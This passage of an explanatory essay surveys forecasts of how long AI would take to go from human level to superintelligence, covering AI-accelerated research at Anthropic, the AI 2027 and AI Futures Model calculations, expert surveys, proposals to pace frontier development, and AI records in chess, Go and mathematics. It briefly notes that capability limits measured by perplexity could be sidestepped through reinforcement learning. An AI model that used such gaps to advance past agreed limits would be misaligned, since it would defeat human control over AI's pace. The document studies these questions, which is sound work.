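By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, but a twelvefold gain in productivity and a doubling of AI progress could both be true.

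Cotra works backwards from the doubling. If training computation grows no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up in effective compute. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they supplied half, three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the computation for experiments has not changed, labour must be multiplied by the square of that increase, or about six to nine. Cotra widens the range to between four and nine to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

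Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary gain from AI may have reached about tenfold, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, a smaller gain from AI would have been enough.

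Ten times the labour here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

### A faster pace and a loop that sustains itself

A doubled rate of progress still leaves open whether the loop can sustain itself. The earlier growth equation shows why, once the human staff and chips also grow. Suppose that together they add to research capacity at a steady rate *n*, while better AI adds η times its own growth rate, *g*. The pace holds steady when the growth in research capacity just offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements:

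λ(n + ηg) = βg, so g = (λn/β) × 1/(1 − r)

Without any feedback from AI, the pace would be λn/β. Feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − r).

| r | Eventual pace of software progress, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.6 | 2.5× |
| 0.67 | 3× |
| 0.8 | 5× |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A loop with an r of 0.5 would double the pace of software progress and then stop accelerating. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would gradually slow. Cotra's reasoning implies a 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress, which would correspond to an r of 0.6 to 0.67 if the pace had already settled and AI were the only cause. That is only slightly above the figure Cunningham and colleagues calculated from older data. If extra chips for experiments caused part of the speed-up, the implied r would be lower.

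But the pace may still be rising. If r is above 1, progress would also reach twice the old rate on its way up, and one year of data is too little to tell that apart from a loop that is about to level off. The better test is whether the pace keeps rising through 2027 by more than the growth in staff and chips can explain.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to.

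## Forecasts of how long the gap will be

In surveys from the early 2010s, AI experts thought superintelligence would probably arrive within thirty years of human-level AI, but gave it little chance of arriving within two. Researchers who built the best-known recent forecasting models estimate the gap at one or two years. These estimates use different starting points, and all of them depend heavily on judgement.

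### Surveys of experts

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within thirty.

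The thirty-year figure depends on who replied. About two-fifths of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and their median was 90%. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to a hundred of the most-cited AI researchers, but only 29 replied, with a median of 50%. Everyone surveyed replied years before the first large language models, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

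AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences similar questions. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of outperforming them at every task. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 authors, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The year in that headline is an estimate of when the gap would begin, not of its length.

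Specialists disagree as well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on whether an intelligence explosion was possible. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely automated research was to speed up progress sharply.

### Models that put the gap near a year

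Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) presents an early and influential model. He estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AGI, then projects how quickly spending, better chips and better algorithms would supply it as AI does more and more of the research.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during that period, and perhaps a hundredfold. At those rates, getting from a fifth of tasks to all of them would take two to six years. He gave even odds that it would take less than three.

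He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people chose to go slower, because AGI would supply an enormous number of AI researchers. But he defines AGI as AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, so much of the progress that falls within the gap under other definitions would already have happened.

In April 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder, and estimated that superintelligence would follow about a year later. In December 2025 their group, the AI Futures Project, replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model. It starts from an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gives a gap of one year. In a podcast interview,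 AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years and roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

| Forecast | Date | Start: AI that | End: AI that | Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 2012–13 (historical) | Does most professions as well as a typical person | Greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | Survey | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
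| AI Impacts | 2022 (historical) | Outperforms people at every task | Is vastly better at all professions | Survey | 60% chance within 30 years |
| Davidson | 2023 (historical) | Does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional | Far surpasses people at nearly all of them | Economic model and judgement | Under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Is a superhuman coder | Is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | Milestones divided by speed-ups | About 1 year |
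| Lifland, AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Is an automated coder | Is superintelligent on nearly the same definition | Simulation, adjusted by judgement | 30% chance under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Kokotajlo's settings, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Same | Same | Simulation | 1 year |
| Lifland on AXRP | Published August 2026 | Same | Same | Judgement | Median 2 years |

An automated coder might still be worse than people at many other jobs. Lifland's median forecast is that it would take 1.25 years to get from an automated coder to AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything. If AGI is defined that strictly, much of his two years would pass before the gap between AGI and superintelligence began.

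Subtracting one published median date from another can easily mislead readers about the gap. Lifland's median dates for those two milestones were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that there are three equally likely futures. The automated coder arrives in 2028 and the next milestone in 2038 in the first, 2032 and 2033 in the second, and 2040 and 2041 in the third. The median dates are 2032 and 2038, six years apart, but the median wait is one year.

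### How AI 2027 turns a century into a year

The AI 2027 forecast is simple enough to rework by hand. For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to reach the next one without AI's help or any increase in the computing power used for training. They then divided that time by their estimate of how much AI would speed up the work at that milestone.

The speed-up grows during each step. If people alone would need *Y* years, and the speed-up rises smoothly from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds, the step takes

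t = Y × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For example, people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A constant fivefold speed-up would cut that to about ten months, but the speed-up rises from fivefold to 25-fold along the way, so the step takes just under five months. The table applies the formula to the forecast's median inputs.

| Step | People alone | Speed-up | Time with AI | Time if every speed-up is halved |
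|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 7.1 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |
| Total | 118 years | | About 10 months | About 21 months |

The full simulation draws its inputs from wide ranges and gives a median of about a year. This is slightly longer than the hand-calculated estimate because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder arrives, to after 2100.

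If the speed-ups were overestimated by a factor of two, the gap would double but still be under two years. The result depends much more on whether the speed-up keeps growing. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years of work would take almost 24 years. If it rose to 25 and stopped there, the gap would be about five years.

The evidence for these speed-ups is thin. For the figure of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied together all the ways in which superhuman researchers might help, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. That gave 417, which they thought was too high. They then tried two methods based on surveys:

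- Making every researcher 30 times as fast would speed up progress only about sevenfold, because each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halved it because copies of one model would share the same blind spots. The result was 26.
- Five current or former employees of AI companies had estimated how much progress would speed up if each person had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to count only software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the AIs would all match the best researcher. The result was 24.

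The two results agree closely, but both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The 19 years for the middle step also rest on a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people would need about ten years of research to build an AI equal to a company's median researcher, and five more to reach the superhuman researcher. That multiplies total effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The step from there to the superintelligent researcher is twice as large on their scale of skill, so effort is multiplied by 1.5 twice more, to almost 34 years, about 19 more than the superhuman researcher took. If reaching the superhuman researcher took ten more years instead of five, the middle step would take people 60 years, and AI would need 11 months instead of less than four.

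Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch, who expected the first step to take nearly twice as long and the second about three times as long. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which makes the factor of 5 for a superhuman coder more plausible. The forecast that AI would do more than a century of human research in less than six months depends on the figures of 250 and 2,000, which nobody can yet test.

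### What the later model changed

The AI Futures Model accounts for growth in computing power, which the older forecast ignored, and for shortages of computing power for experiments. In this model, the gap depends mostly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo expected AI's research taste to improve faster than Lifland did, so he set this parameter to 3.0, while Lifland set it to 2.1. The AI Futures Project found that changing only this number in Kokotajlo's version to Lifland's value lengthens the gap from 1 year to 1.75 years.

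Early results from a test of research taste later persuaded Lifland to raise his setting to 2.3. But in mid-2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model so that better algorithms help only after a new training run. This change lengthened the gap somewhat overall and made very short gaps less likely. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, so the forecasters use their judgement to shorten its estimates.

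News about the group's forecasts usually concerns when the gap will start, which does not determine how long it will last. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both dates moved mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected.

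### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters can make very different predictions from the same evidence. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with outstanding records on general questions. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

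METR then asked what they would predict if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%, so such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

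The two groups disagreed far more about what faster AI would do to the world. For every extreme event in the study, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Their estimates did not converge even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR treats the study as only suggestive, because it was small and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

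Experts have often underestimated AI on specific tests. In late 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, so a few lucky answers would change the score a lot. But the institute had also found that experts underestimated AI on three other benchmarks.

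A different group of forecasters did better. Their combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They also expected human-level AI unusually early, with a median of 2030. But Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores does little to show which view is right.

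The AI 2027 scenario has also held up fairly well so far. By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But this record covers only the years before AI takes over AI research, and nobody has a record of forecasting what happens afterwards.

### Growth spread across the economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that AI would overtake people gradually, as part of growth in the whole economy. He set out much of his case in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everybody else behind.

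Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of useful methods and knowledge, so one brilliant insight would improve only a small part of it. Most innovations are small and come from many places. A company that improves its own tools still depends on suppliers, customers and other people's discoveries, and its rivals copy what works. No company has outgrown the rest of the world economy by improving itself. He therefore expects AI to surpass people at one job after another, in many companies, while the rest of the economy grows too.

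Gradual progress can still be fast. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years in the foraging era, every thousand years in the farming era, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would bring doublings every few weeks or months. If getting from AGI to superintelligence takes as much innovation as ten doublings of the world economy, it would take 150 years at the industrial rate but ten months with monthly doublings. His argument therefore implies a long gap only if AGI does not greatly speed up growth.

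Hanson also used to ask AI researchers how far their specialities had come towards human level in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, which suggested that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. That estimate now looks too long. His view that no project would get far ahead of the rest is better supported, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's record on the Epoch index within days in November 2026.

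Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, made a related argument. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity, while most of the rest comes from giving workers more capital. Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI research requires such a broad range of abilities that AI might automate most other work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI companies have the strongest incentives to automate their own research and plenty of data for doing so, and the early automation of programming supports their view.

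The economy could also change slowly while AI improves quickly. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. He thought businesses would need about ten years to use it that widely, because workers would resist, old procedures would need changing and people would be reluctant to hand over important decisions. Superintelligence could therefore exist for years before its effects were clear in economic statistics.

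### Choosing a slower pace

The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Davidson's forecast likewise applied only if people didn't deliberately slow down, though he thought they should. Governments and companies could make the gap much longer than these forecasts suggest by slowing development.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and check each other's compliance. AI reaches the level of top experts in the mid-2030s and stays there for several years. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas without government action it would have arrived in 2030. The project gives something like this plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

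Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. He opposes a general pause.

In the AI 2027 calculation, waits at the first three milestones would add six to nine months in total, lengthening a ten-month gap to between 16 and 19 months. The delay would be shorter if older models kept making progress during the waits. The same waits would make little difference to a gap of ten years.

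Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He objects that the rules would protect leading companies from competition. The waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, but the cost of testing and risk assessments could burden smaller rivals more. Others want a longer delay. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough to make such systems safe. An American law also could not make Chinese developers wait.

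Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people, instead of setting a fixed wait. Companies would agree on the limit and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The gap would then last as long as the safeguards took to develop. It might never end, because Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

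Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the next piece of text is, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from ten equally likely options.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards for good results. That training can make a model much better at research or programming without making it better at predicting text, so AI could keep moving towards superintelligence while its perplexity stayed within the agreed limit.

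## How fast and how far AI has passed people in single fields

AI has already passed the best people in some fields, such as chess and Go, and its record there is evidence about what could happen after AGI. The record helps in estimating how long AI takes to cross the human range, from a beginner to the best person in a field, and how much headroom there is between the best human performance and the best possible.

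### Why the human range might be narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. If the line also included mice and chimpanzees, he says, the idiot and Einstein would be at almost the same point, because their brains share a design and are about the same size. Bostrom used this picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to suggest that AI might take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then very little time to pass the top. He also thought humans were probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they got there first. AISafety.info, an educational website, compares the range of human intelligence to the range of human sizes, which is a small part of the range of sizes in the universe.

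The argument assumes that AI would not slow down near the human level. It might slow down if it learned mainly by imitating people and ran out of better examples. The argument also assumes that similar brains perform similarly, which is false for many skills. A chess grandmaster and a beginner have the same kind of brain, but the beginner would lose almost every game.

AI could quickly go from matching a beginner to matching the best person even if the range between them is wide, because the time taken also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose AI needs a thousand times as much effective compute to match the best person as to match a beginner. If effective compute doubles every two years, going from one to the other takes twenty years. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it takes three years.

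### Chess and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player who is D points ahead of an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected share of about 91%.

In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in tournaments at a rating of roughly 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. Belle, from Bell Labs, earned the master title in 1983 with a rating of 2,250. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when his rating was about 2,800. Programs took thirty years to go from club player to champion, and the last fourteen of those to go from master to champion.

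Chess programs kept improving. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of about 2,900. Stockfish, one of today's strongest programs, is rated around 3,600, but that rating comes from games against other programs and is only loosely comparable with human ratings. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If the ratings are comparable, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 1.6% of the points against Stockfish, or three draws and no wins in a hundred games.

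Go programs stayed weak for much longer than chess programs. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave a leading program a head start of 29 stones and still won. By 2012 the program Zen could beat a famous professional if it was given a four-stone head start, which put it at about the level of a strong amateur. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, on equal terms in October 2015, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. How long Go programs took to pass people depends heavily on the starting point. Going from strong amateur to the top took about four years, compared with fourteen years from master to champion in chess, but counting from Müller's game it took eighteen.

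Go programs also had plenty of room to improve beyond human level. On DeepMind's rating scale, AlphaGo rose from 3,144 to 3,739 between those two matches. Nineteen months later, DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

A program far stronger than any professional can still have weaknesses that no professional has. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program, using a tactic that another program had found by searching for flaws.

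### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

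In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a known estimate. Two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

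Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted the famous open problems solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, none with AI. For 2026, Pagel counts 13 announced solutions, all produced with AI, though Wikipedia's list of problems did not yet include three of them. The 13 also include an unconfirmed candidate theory in physics.

Such a list could mislead if AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who considers the Riemann hypothesis different because people had said for decades that proving it would be a sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

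Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. But two months earlier, Litt (2026) had written in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were already solving major open questions autonomously.

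### Tests and games with a ceiling

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

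| Skill and starting level | Start | Level of the best people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, from club player | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
| Chess, from master | 1983 | 1997 | 14 years |
| Go, from strong amateur | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years |
| Proving theorems, from school competitions | 2024 | 2026 | About 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% | March 2026 | Not reached on the standard setup by November | More than 8 months |

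ARC-AGI-3 can't show how far AI could surpass people, because people can already solve all of it. Success on it also doesn't guarantee success on similar tests, such as DiG-bench, a set of games that require players to make discoveries. In August 2026, AI models succeeded only 20% of the time on DiG-bench's seventh tier, though some people had scored 100%, according to Clark's *Import AI 469* (2026). Clark expects AI to match people on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027.

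Some activities leave no room to outdo people. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. Draughts leaves very little room. Its greatest champion, Marion Tinsley, lost only a handful of games in more than forty years, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Even chess programs may be getting close to perfect play, since the best ones draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. Occasionally a proof settles how much improvement is still possible. In November 2026, an AI-generated proof from OpenAI did this for matrix multiplication by settling how quickly the work must grow with the size of the matrices.

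Many ordinary tasks are like noughts and crosses, in that people can already do them about as well as possible. A superintelligent cashier could not give more accurate change than a careful human one, though it could serve far more customers at once. AI can therefore be much faster and cheaper than people in a field without doing the work any better.

### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

AI can also be superhuman at hard problems and unreliable at easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had already got wrong. They report that the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers,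 and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

Because the test was based on models' earlier mistakes, error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. But even small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a job requires twenty judgements and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each judgement right 97% of the time would complete only 54% of such jobs, if its mistakes were independent.

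Popular measures of progress can hide how often AI fails. Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026) reports that the length of task AI could do rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, but this measure requires AI to succeed only half the time. A company could not leave AI to do its accounts unsupervised if half of them came out wrong.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks mathematics is a preview of what will happen to AI research. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest.

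His argument starts from the mathematics AI does best, which is solving well-defined problems by connecting known ideas and trying repeatedly. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either.

He adds that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of settled conjectures doesn't give them that. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says one of his two best results is a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove once the groundwork is right. But an AI company mainly wants a method that trains better models, even if nobody understands why it works.

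Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Others had already worked on attention, its central mechanism. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining what was already known. An AI that knows the whole literature and never tires might find many such combinations.

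Progress also depends on training data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study of the initial training of models between 2019 and 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating more of it artificially. Machine learning researchers do that work themselves, without needing experts from every field, so AI could probably take it over along with the rest of their job.

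#### Choosing what to work on

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work is in defining a good measure of progress, which means turning a vague goal into a score that a system cannot raise by cheating. Patel replies that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

These measures can show whether a finished model is better. They are less useful for deciding which of a hundred research programmes should get next year's chips, because most of the programmes will not have produced a model yet. Anthropic's own tests of judgement support Wu on this point. When a researcher had chosen well, models usually suggested a worse next step than the researcher's.

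Mathematicians may keep the job of choosing questions for a different reason. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to ask what they want to make happen. If a question's value depends partly on what people care about, a machine cannot simply discover which questions are best. AI companies have a clearer goal, which helps Patel's case.

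#### Waiting for results

A computer might check a step in a proof in a minute. If a training run takes thirty days, a system working on proofs could get 43,200 results before a system doing AI research got one. Small experiments are much faster, but researchers can see the value of some ideas only in full-size runs. Genewein and colleagues point out that even purely digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments.

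Catalini argues in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* that the resources needed to check an idea vary more between fields than between ideas. Checking takes almost no resources in much of mathematics and software, but a lot in business strategy and frontier science. Conceptual advances can take the longest to check. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, raised the possibility that it can take a century to find out whether one was worthwhile.

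In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on many chips at once. This would make experiments much easier, but he doubts that it would make models dramatically different in nature. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before does not show whether he is right, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

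### The abstraction barrier

A deeper objection is that AI may be unable to go beyond the concepts it learned from people. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because doing so requires an agent with experiences to connect symbols to physical reality. Today's models learn from text in which people have already made that connection. On this view, they outperform people only through greater speed and memory.

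Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. Nobody could run the pre-Newtonian test, because far too little text survives from that period. A model trained on the surviving text might fail because it had too little data.

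The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which help show how much the recent results count against the barrier. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules or concepts, as AlphaGo did with a move against Lee Sedol that astonished commentators. Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory. Genewein and colleagues say AI's achievements so far arguably belong mostly to the first two kinds.

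Most of AI's mathematical work in 2026 fits that description. Mathematicians had already posed the famous problems and defined the terms. AI disproved two well-known conjectures, one about distances between points and one in algebra, by finding counterexamples. Finding a counterexample can be extremely hard even when it requires no new concept.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be an exception, but nobody has read it. It is about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would fill more than 250,000 pages. Pagel thinks the proof almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques. The barrier allows new connections, which would be combinational creativity, but a new concept that solved a problem people had failed to solve for 167 years would be strong evidence against the barrier.

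A candidate theory of quantum gravity, posted in November 2026, comes closer to Hassabis's test. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed it over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. It is weak evidence for now, because a person guided the work and physicists don't yet know whether the theory is right.

Game-playing programs are better evidence that machines can form their own concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games, and taught them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then solved more of the positions that illustrated those concepts than they had before. So a system with good feedback can find useful abstractions that even the best human experts lack. Lerchner could reply that people had supplied the board and the rules. Physics is harder because nobody supplies the rules and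 a new concept has to agree with experiments.

Together, these results make the strongest form of the barrier unlikely, but they don't show that AI can invent concepts in every science. Even if the barrier exists, it may not prevent superintelligence, since large groups of human-level AIs might still far exceed people. But if general superintelligence required new concepts drawn from the physical world, AI could improve only as fast as experiments allowed, and the gap would be longer.

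### From single fields to general superintelligence

The record in single fields is strong evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI will pass people at everything, partly because it only shows how long AI took in fields where it has already passed them. If AI takes two years to pass people in each of nine fields and thirty years in a tenth, a survey after five years would include only the nine, and the average would be two years.

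Chess, Go and formal proofs all have rules that let a computer recognise success, so AI can practise on a huge scale. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. That would cover a great deal of AI research, but less of politics, management or literature.

How well success in one field predicts success in others also depends on the kind of system. Deep Blue's chess victory was almost no evidence of what AI could do in other fields, and Genewein and colleagues exclude such specialised systems from their definition of ASI. Today's language models, by contrast, write proofs and software and solve unfamiliar puzzles. Patel points out that the transformer was invented for translation and now also generates images, and that reasoning methods first developed on school mathematics and simple programming have helped in many other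 areas.

But improvement in every field need not bring every field to human level. Patel himself calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't edit his videos. He expects AI research to close such gaps by making as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes this step from automated AI research to general superintelligence as almost the default story of AI progress. The step depends on whether better AI research also improves the skills that are hardest to test. More solved conjectures would be poor evidence that it does. Rapid gains at work like video editing would be better evidence, because success there depends on human judgement and nobody can generate millions of automatically marked exercises.

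## What people mean by godlike AI, and the argument for it
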